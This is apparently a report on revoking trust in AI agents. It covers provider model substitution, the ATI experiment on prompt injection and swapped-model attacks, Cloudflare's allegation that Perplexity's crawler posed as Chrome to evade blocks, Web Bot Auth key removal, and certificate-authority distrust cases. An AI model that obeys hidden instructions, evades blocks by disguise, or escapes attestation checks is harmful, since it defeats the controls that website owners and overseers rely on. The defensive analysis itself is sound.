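A provider may send a customer's request to a different model from the one the customer chose. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic can pass it to an Opus model. Anthropic's apps do this by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, but API customers have to turn it on for every call. As of September 2026, blocked requests in biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. An agent set up to use Fable 5 could therefore run on three different models.

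The model can also change within a single answer. If a classifier intervenes, the first model's text stays and the second continues from it, as Bricken and colleagues explain. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model without any marker in the text. Only the agent whose request the classifier blocked changes models, so one sub-agent may be on Opus 4.8 while the agent that started it and that agent's other sub-agents remain on Fable 5.

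Bricken and colleagues warn developers that usage statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a substitution occurs. A credential that names the requested model will be wrong in the same cases. If the bookkeeping agent's credential names Fable 5, the bank would accept a payment that Opus 4.8 had prepared, even if Opus 4.8 turns out to be dangerous.

Even rare substitutions would affect many agents. If each request has a probability *p* of going to another model, and the requests are independent, the probability that an agent has used that model at least once after *n* requests is

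1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, the result is 63%. Anthropic's guide does not give a rate, so the 1% is only an illustration, and blocked requests probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Still, a rule that counted every agent that had ever used Opus 4.8 as an Opus 4.8 agent would include many that had hardly used it.

The bank could instead ask which model produced each request. The provider would sign a short record with every answer, and the agent would attach the record to its request to the bank. This would catch a switch of models between one payment and the next, but it would miss a plan that a dangerous model wrote at 10:00 and a safe one carried out at 10:05, unless the agent also kept the records from earlier steps.

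Users may not know about a change either. At launch Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's answers about how to build powerful AI models, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course within days after criticism that it was downgrading requests quietly. According to its current help page, Anthropic intends the switch to be visible for certain tasks, including a narrow set of AI development tasks.

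#### Safeguards and fine-tuning

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A credential that named only "Claude Fable 5" would not distinguish the June service from the July one, even though the service was suspended so that it could be changed.

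A hash of the weights is more exact, but it does not identify the safeguards around a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and the difference that mattered to officials was in their safeguards. If both services load identical weights, a relying party could not tell them apart by comparing hashes. It would also need the version of the safeguards, which only the provider could supply.

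Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to suit it to a task, causes the opposite difficulty. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy would not match the entry for the original even if it still had the original's flaw. Converting the weights to a smaller format would have the same effect. The bank could refuse all models derived from the original, but it would need a truthful record of which model each one came from. It would also refuse copies whose owners had trained the flaw away.

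Self-hosting makes each of these changes harder to detect. When a model runs on Anthropic's servers, the company can record which version and which classifiers were used. People who run an open-weight model themselves can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards or switch versions without telling anyone.

"Every agent of this model" can mean agents that requested a particular version, received answers from it, or run a model descended from it. An issuer would have to choose one meaning before an incident, because relying parties could not apply a revocation consistently if each chose its own.

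### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested both revocation and model checks on working agents. They simulated eight organisations, each with the same five agents. Four did the work of a university's admissions, financial aid, registrar and advising offices. The fifth, a liaison, was the only agent that could contact another organisation. Each organisation had its own issuer, which could vouch only for that organisation's agents, and there was no root above the eight issuers.

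A program outside the agents' models checked their requests, in five stages:

1. Identity: the sender has signed the request with its own key.
2. Trust: a recognised issuer signed the sender's certificate, the certificate is in date, and nobody has revoked the sender's organisation.
3. Attestation: the agent's model, its web search tool and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions) match the approved versions.
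4. Policy: each use of a database follows certain rules, such as not changing another organisation's records.
5. Accountability: a signed log records each allowed action. This stage does not block anything.

Nguyen and Husain added the four blocking stages one at a time to see what each contributed. They tested 14 attacks, most of them in 75 trials (five wordings on five language models, repeated three times). The attacks involved at most two of the eight organisations. Five judge models voted on whether the system had stopped the attack in each trial. With all four stages on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%.

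| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped after the trust stage | Stopped after the attestation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised partner sends content with a hidden instruction | 37% | 93% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces the registrar agent's model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Notes that an agent reads contain a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% | 52% |

#### Revoking a partner organisation

In the first attack, a compromised partner shares onboarding material that contains hidden text. Without any checks, the attack failed in 37% of trials. When the receiving organisation had revoked the partner, its software blocked all communication with the partner, and the attack failed in 93% of trials.

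The remaining 7% is five trials out of 75, but the judges decided that the attack had succeeded in only one of them. In the other four, no judge returned a verdict, and Nguyen and Husain counted those as failures. In the later rounds, with more checks switched on, the system stopped all of these attacks.

This is good evidence that a check outside the model works more reliably than the model's own caution. Each trial began with the revocation already in place, so the trials did not measure the speed of revocation. Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute revocations among organisations or measure how long recovery takes.

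The experiment also tested only the revocation of a whole organisation. This blocks every request from the partner, but the experiment did not count how many legitimate requests would be blocked. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, the success rate was 91% with the checks off and 92% with them on. That test measured the side effects of the checks but not of cutting off a partner.

#### Detecting a swapped model

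In the second attack, an attacker secretly replaces the registrar agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model. The agent's key and certificate stay the same, so the identity and trust stages find nothing wrong. The replacement model also performs the agent's tasks, so the attack succeeded every time without the attestation stage. That stage compares the running model with the approved one, and it blocked every attempt.

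The jump from 0% to 100% looks stronger than it is. The software compared two records of the model inside the same process as the agent, and the report it received was accurate each time. An attacker who controlled the machine could have changed the report along with the model. Hardware attestation would make this harder, but the prototype does not include it. The check also ran only when a request first entered the system, not at the agents the request reached afterwards.

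The experiment also did not test whether one organisation can detect a swapped model at another. In simulated dealings between two organisations, the model check applied to the first agent the request reached, which belonged to the organisation making the check. A bank making this check would have confirmed its own agent's model rather than the model of the customer's agent.

Nguyen and Husain have since released a software package that does check the caller. The caller's issuer writes the approved model into the agent's token. With every request, the caller's host signs a report of what is running, and the receiver compares the report with the token. Nguyen and Husain found no other open-source tool that gives a receiving organisation this information. But the results come from the simulation, not the package, and the package still depends on the host's report being true.

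#### Whether flaws follow the model

The third attack in the table, prompt injection, hides an instruction in notes that an agent has to read. The results give some support for grouping agents by model, since two of the five models never resisted the attack and another resisted in 93% of trials. ATI's checks made no difference, because the agent had a valid identity and was running its approved model. A bank worried about this attack might therefore have good reason to treat agents on the weakest models differently. The average across all five models, about 52%, would be misleading for any one of them.

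ATI has no operation for cutting off one model version. Its model check detects whether an agent departs from what the caller's organisation has approved, so an agent running a dangerous version would pass if the organisation had approved that version. A receiver that used the package could filter on the version in the token, much as it could with APKI's provenance field, but Nguyen and Husain did not test how many agents such a rule would block or how many of those would be harmless.

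## Removing one developer from a gatekeeper's list

The ATI simulation did not measure what is lost when one organisation cuts off another, but Apple and Cloudflare have both done this to real businesses. Apple, which controls what software an iPhone will run, cut off apps made by Facebook and then by Google in January 2019, and both companies had to wait until Apple restored their access. Cloudflare, which screens visitors for a large share of the world's websites, withdrew its approval of the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025. If Cloudflare's account is right, Perplexity already had a way round the ban.

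### Apple's revocation of two companies' certificates

People normally get iPhone apps from Apple's App Store. A company can instead use the Apple Developer Enterprise Program to give private apps to its staff and test new ones before release (Meyer, 2019, *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*). The company signs these apps with an enterprise certificate, and the phone will not run them unless that certificate is valid.

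Facebook used the programme to distribute an app to the public that collected users' data, and it paid people as young as 13 to install it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). Apple called this use of the programme a clear breach of their agreement and revoked Facebook's certificate on 30 January 2019.

MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019) reported that all of Facebook's internal apps needed that certificate, so they all stopped working. Staff lost the apps they used to arrange transport, order lunch and test unreleased versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. MobileSyrup (2019) reported that a company memo told them to download the public versions instead.

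Google had broken the same rule with an app called Screenwise Meter, which offered gift cards to people who let Google see how they used their phones. Apple revoked Google's certificate on 31 January. According to iMore's *Facebook, Google sacrifice internal iOS apps just to harvest more user data*, the revocation stopped test versions of Maps, Hangouts and Gmail from working, along with the company's bus and cafe apps.

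Google's apps were down for about five hours, according to AppleInsider's *Apple restores Google enterprise developer certificate after five-hour ban*. Facebook's outage lasted into a second day, although Facebook regained access several hours before Google, as 9to5Google reported. Google apologised, said Screenwise Meter should never have been in the programme, and disabled it on Apple devices.

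Facebook was still getting its internal apps running after Apple restored its certificate, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Restores Internal iOS Apps for Both Google and Facebook*. Facebook may have had to sign the apps again and send out new copies.

#### Would separate certificates have helped?

Facebook's public apps kept working because they were distributed through the App Store and did not depend on the enterprise certificate. This separation existed for other reasons, but it limited the outage to employees.

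If Facebook had signed the data-collecting app with a separate certificate, Apple could have stopped that app without disabling the lunch menu app. But Apple might not have chosen to. It warned that any developer who gave such apps to consumers would have "their certificates revoked", and TidBITS called the revocation a punishment. A gatekeeper that objects to a company's conduct can revoke all of that company's certificates, however finely they are divided among its apps.

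Facebook also bore most of the loss, and could end it by settling with Apple. If a gatekeeper revoked an agent platform, much of the loss would fall on customers who had broken no rule, as it would with a Microsoft blueprint that many customers share. Those customers might have no contact with the gatekeeper and no way to correct what the platform had done.

### Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity

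Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and handles around 20% of global web traffic, according to PC Gamer. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, automated visitors that it has identified and considers well behaved. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare's policy grants these bots access on condition that they follow rules such as obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may fetch.

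The case began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. Tech.co's *Cloudflare Says Perplexity’s AI Bots Ignore No-Crawl Directives* reports that they had barred Perplexity from their sites in robots.txt and blocked its two declared crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) by name. Perplexity still obtained their content, even though they could see the blocks working.

Cloudflare set up several test websites that barred all automated access. When it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler there, it observed Perplexity using a generic browser identity imitating Google Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare reported that these requests came from network addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and that the addresses and networks changed in response to blocking. It counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared user agent.

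Perplexity rejected the finding. According to *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, it replied that Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser for AI agents that Perplexity used only occasionally, for Perplexity's own. It also argued that its agents fetch pages only when a user asks for something specific. Daring Fireball (2025) summarised the rest of the reply as accusing Cloudflare of incompetence, seeking publicity and obscuring its method.

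Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the dispute, since a month earlier it had started to block AI crawlers by default and let websites charge them. But BrowserBase traffic would explain the daily count more easily than the behaviour on the test websites, where a crawler posing as Chrome appeared when Cloudflare blocked the declared one. Perplexity's point about user requests raises the separate question of whether robots.txt should bind an agent acting at a person's request. Even if it shouldn't, that would not explain why the agent should pretend to be Chrome.

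#### What the removal changed

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified list and added detection of the undeclared crawler to the blocking rules it manages for customers. A site that admitted all verified bots would no longer automatically admit Perplexity's declared crawlers, though the owner could presumably still allow them by name.

The first step, removing verified status, affected the requests that Perplexity declared as its own. By Cloudflare's figures, Perplexity made roughly three to eight of these for every undeclared request, and customers who had blocked the declared crawlers found that the blocks worked. Cloudflare did not consider those crawlers harmless, because it says they had also tried to fetch pages that websites had closed to them. Removing verified status could not affect requests that claimed to come from an ordinary browser. Only the second step could stop those,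 and it depended on Cloudflare recognising that they came from Perplexity.

### Signed requests under Web Bot Auth

Cloudflare and Perplexity could disagree about millions of requests a day because an ordinary web request does not prove who sent it. Any program can copy a crawler's name, and many customers of one cloud company may share its network addresses. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare introduced in May 2025, adds a signature to requests that others cannot forge.

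*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Like APKI, it is still a draft, but according to the IETF's record it has the support of an IETF working group, which APKI does not.

An agent adds three items to each request:

- a signature;
- a list of what the signature covers, with a start time, an end time and an identifier for the key;
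- the web address (URL) at which the agent's provider publishes its public keys.

The website fetches the file of keys, known as a directory, and uses the right key to verify the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with a key from that directory signed the request, but not whether the agent is honest, who operates it, or whether it has permission for what it is asking. Meunier and Major leave the website to determine those things.

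The agent's identity is the URL, so a provider can replace its keys without losing its identity, and a website can limit or block everything that arrives under one URL. The directories have no root above them, and a provider can publish one without anyone's approval.

Approval comes from separate lists. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a registry, a plain file of directory URLs that anyone can write and any website can import. Cloudflare publishes one for the bots it trusts. Dropping a provider from a registry resembles what happened to Perplexity, because the provider loses its approval only at websites that follow the list. A website that accepts agents from either of two registries would keep admitting the provider until both had dropped it. The protocol gives websites no way to warn one another.

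### One purchase, before and after the key is removed

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses Web Bot Auth for shopping. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how Cloudflare checks the signatures on behalf of shops. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has to buy printer paper with the company's Visa card from an online shop that uses Cloudflare.

1. Visa vets the agent in advance. On approval the agent receives its own signing key, VentureBeat reports, and the matching public key goes into a directory that Visa hosts.
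2. The agent asks for the page that sells printer paper. Its signature covers the shop's address and the page, and comes with start and end times, the key's identifier, a random number and a tag for browsing.
3. Cloudflare confirms that the signature is there and reads the key's identifier. If it does not already have a copy of the key, it fetches one from the directory.
4. It checks that the time is between the start and the end, that no recent request used the same random number, and that the tag is a valid one.
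5. It rebuilds the exact text that the agent should have signed, and verifies the signature with the key.
6. To pay, the agent sends a new signed request with a different tag, and Cloudflare repeats the checks. The shop then takes the payment.

Mastercard's Agent Pay works the same way but uses Mastercard's own directory. In both schemes, the random number stops a thief from copying the agent's order and sending it again.

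Now suppose the agent's platform uses a single key for the agents of 500 companies, and some of those agents start placing fraudulent orders. Visa deletes the key at 14:00 on Monday. Cloudflare last fetched it at 13:00.

At 14:05 the bookkeeping agent orders more paper. Cloudflare still has its copy of the key, so step 3 does not involve the directory, and both this order and the fraudulent ones succeed. Lohe and Allen do not say how long Cloudflare keeps a key. If it kept keys for 24 hours, as in the Web Bot Auth draft's example directory, the platform's agents could keep shopping until 13:00 on Tuesday, 23 hours after Visa's decision.

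Once that copy expires, Cloudflare returns to the directory and finds no key. Step 3 then fails for the agents of all 500 companies. The agents can still sign correctly, but Cloudflare cannot verify their signatures.

#### What still works without the key

The shop may still serve the agent. Meunier and Major distinguish an invalid signature, which fails a check, from an unverified one, for which the website lacks the key. They advise websites to treat a request with an unverified signature as neither trusted nor false, and to put it through their usual bot screening.

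The agent loses its privileged treatment. Lohe and Allen announced rules that would let shops admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, bypassing their other defences against bots. Without the key, the bookkeeping agent has to get through those defences like any other program, which might make no noticeable difference at a shop where they are weak.

The company's card also remains valid. An agent that has the card number could open an ordinary browser and check out as a guest. The bank that issued the card can still refuse the payment, a second check that most websites don't have. But to do so, the bank needs some sign that a delisted agent placed the order, and an agent that has stopped signing doesn't provide one.

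An open session could also outlast the key. To save work, a website may verify one signature and then give the agent a session credential for its later requests. Meunier and Major warn that this extends the agent's access unless the session expires no later than the signature. A website that issued week-long sessions would have to cancel them separately.

### Who can remove a key, and how quickly

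| Action | Who can take it | Where it has an effect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a key from a provider's directory | The provider | Websites that verify its agents | As each website's copy expires |
| Delete a key from a payment network's directory | Visa or Mastercard | Shops that rely on that directory | As each copy expires |
| Drop a provider from a registry | Whoever maintains the registry | Websites that import it | As each website imports the new list |
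| Block a provider's URL | A website, or a company that screens its traffic | That website | Once the new setting is in force |

On the open web, only the provider can delete its own keys, so deletion helps if a key is stolen but not if the provider itself is misbehaving. Visa and Mastercard host their own directories, so they should be able to delete a provider's keys without its cooperation. Neither Lohe and Allen nor Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a procedure for doing so or what would justify it.

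Meunier and Major say that deleting a key is "not a revocation mechanism" and that their draft contains none. The provider cannot notify websites of the deletion, so it must wait for them to fetch the directory again. The provider chooses how long websites may keep a copy. Reducing that limit from a day to five minutes would cut the worst-case delay to five minutes at websites that obey it, but each of them would have to fetch the directory up to 288 times a day. The shorter limit would also help only if the provider had set it before the theft, because websites that already hold a day-long copy need not fetch a new one until it expires.

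The draft presents short-lived signatures as the only faster remedy and recommends that they expire within 24 hours. They help if somebody has copied a signed request, because the copy soon stops working, but they don't help if a thief has the private key.

Two details of the checking procedure can defeat a deletion:

- If the directory is unreachable, the website must not discard the copy it has. Otherwise a provider's outage would cut off all its agents, much as a failed heartbeat service would. But this means that a provider cannot withdraw a key by taking its directory offline. It has to publish a directory that lacks the key. An attacker who could keep websites from reaching the new directory might keep a stolen key alive, although the draft is unclear about how long a website may rely on an old copy.
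- The website has to store each key together with the URL it came from. If it stores the key alone, an agent can sign with a key from one directory and claim the URL of another. The company whose URL it claims cannot stop this by deleting keys, because the website never consults that company's directory.

If a provider will not cooperate, blocking its URL is the better remedy. Cloudflare could block the URL for all the websites that follow its rules. This would be much faster than waiting for each website to decide, but a mistake by Cloudflare would spread just as quickly.

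### Whether a key stands for a platform, an agent or a model

Under Web Bot Auth, a key belongs to the agent's provider, which decides how many agents share it. Meunier and Major advise against using one key for unrelated agents. If a provider wants websites to tell two agents apart, it should give each its own key and directory.

Visa's keys belong to approved agents. Lohe and Allen also describe authenticating each "agent developer", the company that builds a shopping agent, so an approved agent is probably a product rather than a single running copy. If so, removing its key would affect everyone who shops with that product.

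Neither arrangement identifies the model. Web Bot Auth has no field for one, and Lohe and Allen's example of a signed shopping request does not include one either. Cloudflare's sample registry lists a directory at chatgpt.com. A website that blocked that URL would refuse signed requests from OpenAI's own service. Like blocking an APKI issuer, however, this would not stop another company's agent that ran on the same model.

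Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for building and running agents. As of October 2025, its cloud browser signed requests with one key shared by all the service's customers, so a website could accept all of those customers' agents or none of them. Cloudflare reported that Amazon intended to give each customer a separate key once the protocol had matured, so that websites could judge customers individually.

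With 500 customers, this would let a website block one bad customer without also blocking the 499 harmless ones. However, a block on a single key lasts only until the customer gets a new one, because a website can connect a new key to an old one only through the directory's URL. If all 500 keys were in one directory, the customer could escape the block at the next routine key replacement, and blocking the directory's URL would again block all 500 customers.

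The platform could avoid both problems by giving each customer a different URL under its own domain. The draft already allows agents to point to a file of keys at a specific URL within a domain. A website could then block one customer's URL permanently, or apply a rule to the whole domain if the platform itself were at fault, without any hierarchy of certificates.

A request can also carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the cloud browser it uses. The website verifies each separately, so it could refuse the agent without refusing the browser service. If BrowserBase and Perplexity had both signed requests this way, Cloudflare could have checked whose requests it was counting. The browser's signature proves only that it passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, not that the agent's owner authorised the browser to act.

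### Agents that stop signing

An iPhone will not run a private app without a valid certificate, so Facebook could not keep its internal apps running by omitting the certificate. The web has no such rule. Meunier and Major point out that most requests carry no signature and that a missing one is not evidence of anything. The sender might be a person, or a harmless program whose owner has never heard of Web Bot Auth. Their draft does not require websites to treat unsigned requests differently, and they write that it gives websites no grounds to do so.

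A delisted agent can drop its signature and present itself as Chrome, which Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, or it can keep signing under a new URL. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant to let honest agents build a reputation. A new URL has no reputation, so a website that gives privileges only to familiar agents loses little when a banned provider returns under another name. Visa's vetting is a stronger barrier if Visa recognises the provider when it reapplies.

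Like the bank, a website cannot insist on a credential, because that would shut out nearly all its human visitors too. Cloudflare chose to detect disguised agents as a compromise, but even a detector that seldom errs can block more people than agents when nearly all the visitors are people. As an invented example, suppose a shop gets 100,000 unsigned visits a day, 1,000 of them from disguised agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would block 900 agents and 990 people.

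Such measures also give harmless agents a reason to sign, since an agent without a signature might be mistaken for a disguised one. A delisted agent, however, has a reason to stop signing. While it signed, the website could identify it in its logs, limit how fast it fetched pages and contact its provider. After delisting, the website may no longer be able to identify it. Microsoft warns of a similar problem, that blocked teams may rebuild their agents on generic accounts.

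The shop can wrongly flag fewer people by screening unsigned visitors only at checkout, where a mistake would be expensive. If 2,000 of the 99,000 people go on to pay, the same detector would flag about 20 people instead of 990. The shop could ask those 20 to confirm the purchase through their bank, which is less of a burden than being turned away. This protects the shop against a delisted agent that tries to buy something, but not against one that only copies its pages, which was the complaint against Perplexity.

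## How browsers withdraw trust from certificate authorities

A website needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, whereas a delisted agent can still visit websites without signing its requests. The browser, as the relying party, checks the website's certificate and warns the user if it does not trust the issuer. Certificate authorities, the companies and public bodies that issue these certificates, therefore depend on a few browser makers. Four times between 2011 and 2025, browser makers withdrew trust from authorities that had many harmless customers, and each time they limited the damage differently.

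### Who decides

Each of the main browser makers relies on a list of trusted roots, called a root store. Google and Mozilla can each stop trusting a root without approval from a court or regulator. Google alone decides which roots Chrome trusts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Mozilla's policy lets it disable or remove any certificate at any time and for any reason, according to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015).

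A reader commenting on Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) objected that the removal made Mozilla judge, jury and executioner and harmed many innocent certificate holders. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that no certificate authority has a right to be included in Firefox and that users who disagree can choose another browser. That is a fair answer for users, but a website can't choose its visitors' browsers.

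Google blocks intermediate issuers by sending Chrome a list of refused certificates, called a CRLSet. The list includes every revoked intermediate issuer under the roots that Chrome trusts, so Chrome can check an issuer's status without sending a query that an attacker could block. It includes a revoked website certificate only if the authority gave a stolen key or a withdrawn privilege as the reason. Firefox has a similar list, called OneCRL.

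To stop trusting a root certificate, the browser maker changes its root store. Chrome typically receives the change within 24 hours, without a new version of the browser. If a company has turned off these updates, the change arrives with the next full upgrade. Chrome on iPhones doesn't use Google's root store, because Apple's policies prevent it. Delays were longer in 2011. According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*, Windows Vista and later versions checked for changes to Microsoft's list every seven days, while Windows XP needed a security patch.

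A company can also override Google's decision on its own computers by installing a root certificate there. This is useful for private networks, but it means that a browser maker's decision may not apply to every copy of its browser.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the official investigation, reconstructs how an intruder took over DigiNotar's systems.

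The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the forgeries it knew about. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August, however, somebody published an unrevoked forged certificate for Google's websites. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

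#### Why DigiNotar could not simply revoke the forgeries

The investigators identified 531 forged certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had full control of all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and had deleted or altered records on them. The logs were on the same servers, so a log with no sign of forgery was not reliable evidence that none had occurred. Several servers also contained serial numbers that matched no certificate in the company's official records.

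DigiNotar's software may have been able to produce forged certificates with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the key. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so revoking such a forgery would also have revoked the genuine certificate.

On 1 September DigiNotar changed how its online status server answered queries, which, according to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, effectively revoked the remaining forged certificates. But this protected only people whose browsers queried the server. Internet Explorer 6 did not support such queries, and attackers already intercepting a user's traffic could have blocked them.

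*More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) confirmed that Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from its trusted list on 29 August. Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its products the same week. It gave three reasons: DigiNotar had known of some forged certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were using them.

Mozilla had been milder with Comodo, another authority breached earlier that year. Comodo detected the forged certificates, contained the problem and reported it at once, so Mozilla could block only those certificates. It could not do the same for DigiNotar because it had no complete list of the forgeries. Veditz acknowledged the harm to innocent customers but argued that continuing to trust DigiNotar would endanger many more people. He did not say how many people were in either group, though the attack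 in Iran makes his judgement understandable.

#### The exemption for government certificates

DigiNotar issued certificates to Dutch public bodies through a separate intermediate issuer authorised by the Dutch state's root. Removing DigiNotar's roots would not have affected that issuer, because its chain led to a different root. Browsers had to block the issuer explicitly to reject every certificate from DigiNotar.

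At first, Mozilla exempted the government certificates from the removal. The Dutch government's computer emergency team had assured Mozilla that DigiNotar issued them independently of its other certificates and that the intruder had not reached them. Mozilla defended the exemption in the public record of the change against a critic who thought it contradicted the decision to remove DigiNotar.

The exemption lasted only a few days. After an audit, the government withdrew its assurance, and on 2 September Mozilla announced that it would refuse all DigiNotar certificates. The final report supports the reversal, because the server that issued government certificates was among the eight the intruder controlled and also contained unexplained serial numbers.

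The government issuer therefore had a separate name and root, but it shared its defences with other issuers. There was better evidence that the issuers of certificates for retail card payments were protected. Their signing keys worked only after someone inserted a smartcard, and DigiNotar reported that this card had been in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder could not sign anything with those keys, even while controlling the payment server. An organisation that wants one agent issuer to survive an attack on another would need to protect their signing keys separately, as well as giving them separate names in the hierarchy.

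#### Effects on Dutch services

The Dutch interior minister held an emergency press conference in the middle of the night on 2 September, and the government withdrew its trust in all DigiNotar certificates. *DigiNotar* (van der Meulen, 2013) calls this the beginning of the country's first digital disaster.

Many public services depended on this type of government certificate. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* lists tax assessments, employee insurance and DigiD, the system people use to identify themselves to public bodies. Notaries and bailiffs also used the certificates, for example to make entries in the land register. According to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*, the government took control of DigiNotar and warned residents that they could no longer trust the identity system.

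Microsoft was preparing an update that would block every DigiNotar issuer, including the one for government certificates. Forstrom announced that Microsoft would delay the update in the Netherlands for one week, at the Dutch government's request, so that public bodies could replace their certificates. eWeek reported that Microsoft checked each computer's location to decide whether to install the update. Dutch users could install it manually if they wanted the protection sooner.

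The delay gave public bodies time and kept government websites available, but it also left any undiscovered forgeries usable for longer. The risk was smaller on Windows Vista and later versions, where Microsoft had already removed the two roots that all the forgeries it knew of depended on. Windows XP did not yet have that protection, so the delay put its users in the Netherlands at greater risk.

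The delay also worked only because Microsoft could tell roughly where the relying parties were. A Dutch website still lost visitors abroad as soon as their computers installed the update. Mozilla worked with the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom to contact the operators of affected websites individually. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* records that DigiNotar went bankrupt.

### CNNIC and MCS Holdings, 2015

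CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, had a root that browsers trusted. It used that root to authorise an intermediate issuer for MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, as a 23-day test. The contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains it had registered, but the intermediate issuer's own certificate didn't limit which websites it could vouch for, so browsers couldn't enforce the restriction.

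MCS put the issuer's key in a firewall that could intercept encrypted connections. When people on its network visited outside websites, the firewall automatically issued certificates for those sites, including some of Google's. Any browser that trusted CNNIC would have trusted these certificates too, unless it separately checked which issuers Google used.

#### Blocking the intermediate issuer, then the root

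Google learned of the certificates on 20 March 2015 and blocked MCS's issuer in Chrome through a CRLSet (Langley, *Maintaining digital certificate security*, 2015). Mozilla blocked it through OneCRL. CNNIC revoked its authorisation of MCS on 22 March. It maintained that MCS had used the certificates only for internal laboratory tests (CNNIC, *Clarification on some media’s claim*, 2015). Google also found no sign of abuse outside MCS's test network.

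These steps dealt with the immediate danger, and the issuer's certificate would have expired on 3 April anyway. Mozilla still had to decide whether to keep trusting CNNIC. It concluded that CNNIC had broken both its own published rules and Mozilla's by giving unlimited authority to a company whose security CNNIC had not examined. Mozilla also thought an audit could easily have missed the problem, because auditors check only a small sample of certificates and the issuer's certificate would have expired before the audit.

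Google and Mozilla both decided to distrust CNNIC's two roots while protecting websites that already had CNNIC certificates, but in different ways. Google announced on 1 April that a future version of Chrome would drop the roots but would still accept existing certificates on a public list for a limited time.

Mozilla kept CNNIC's roots in Firefox but refused any certificate issued under them with a start date on or after 1 April 2015. CNNIC could get around this rule by backdating new certificates, because a certificate authority sets the start date itself. Mozilla therefore said in *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) that it would ask CNNIC for a list of all its valid certificates and publish it. If anyone later found an unlisted certificate with an earlier start date, Mozilla could take further action.

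Backdating was a realistic worry. In 2016 it emerged that WoSign, another Chinese authority, had issued a certificate dated December 2015 that used an outdated signing method, which industry rules banned from January 2016. Mozilla later made its rule stricter by giving Firefox its own list of older CNNIC certificates to accept, so a backdated certificate would fail unless it was already on the list.

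An allow-list of this kind needs a complete record of the good certificates, which CNNIC could supply but DigiNotar could not. It also has to reach relying parties before the listed credentials expire, which is easy with year-long certificates but not with hour-long agent credentials.

#### Limiting an issuer instead of removing it

Mozilla compared the case with three earlier ones in which an intermediate issuer's key had ended up in a device that intercepted connections.

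- In 2012 Trustwave admitted that it had deliberately issued two intermediate certificates for this purpose. Mozilla blocked them but did not punish Trustwave, and gave all authorities two months to find and revoke any others.
- In 2013 TurkTrust issued intermediate certificates by mistake. Mozilla blocked them and delayed TurkTrust's application for a new root for about five months.
- Later in 2013 ANSSI, the French government's authority, found that another part of the government had misused an intermediate issuer. Mozilla blocked it and restricted ANSSI's roots to .fr and 12 other domain endings for French territories.

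The French restriction reduced the harm that another mistake could cause without removing the authority. French public websites kept working, but Firefox would reject a forged certificate for a .com address. The restriction was practical because the browser can compare the domain in the address bar with the certificate. A bank could similarly restrict an agent issuer to the domain of the company that owns the issuer. But it could not reliably restrict the issuer to one model, because nothing in an ordinary request proves which model produced it.

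### Symantec, 2017–2018

In 2017, Google concluded that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had failed to supervise outside companies that issued certificates on its behalf. Removing Symantec's roots at once would have broken many websites, so Google withdrew trust in stages.

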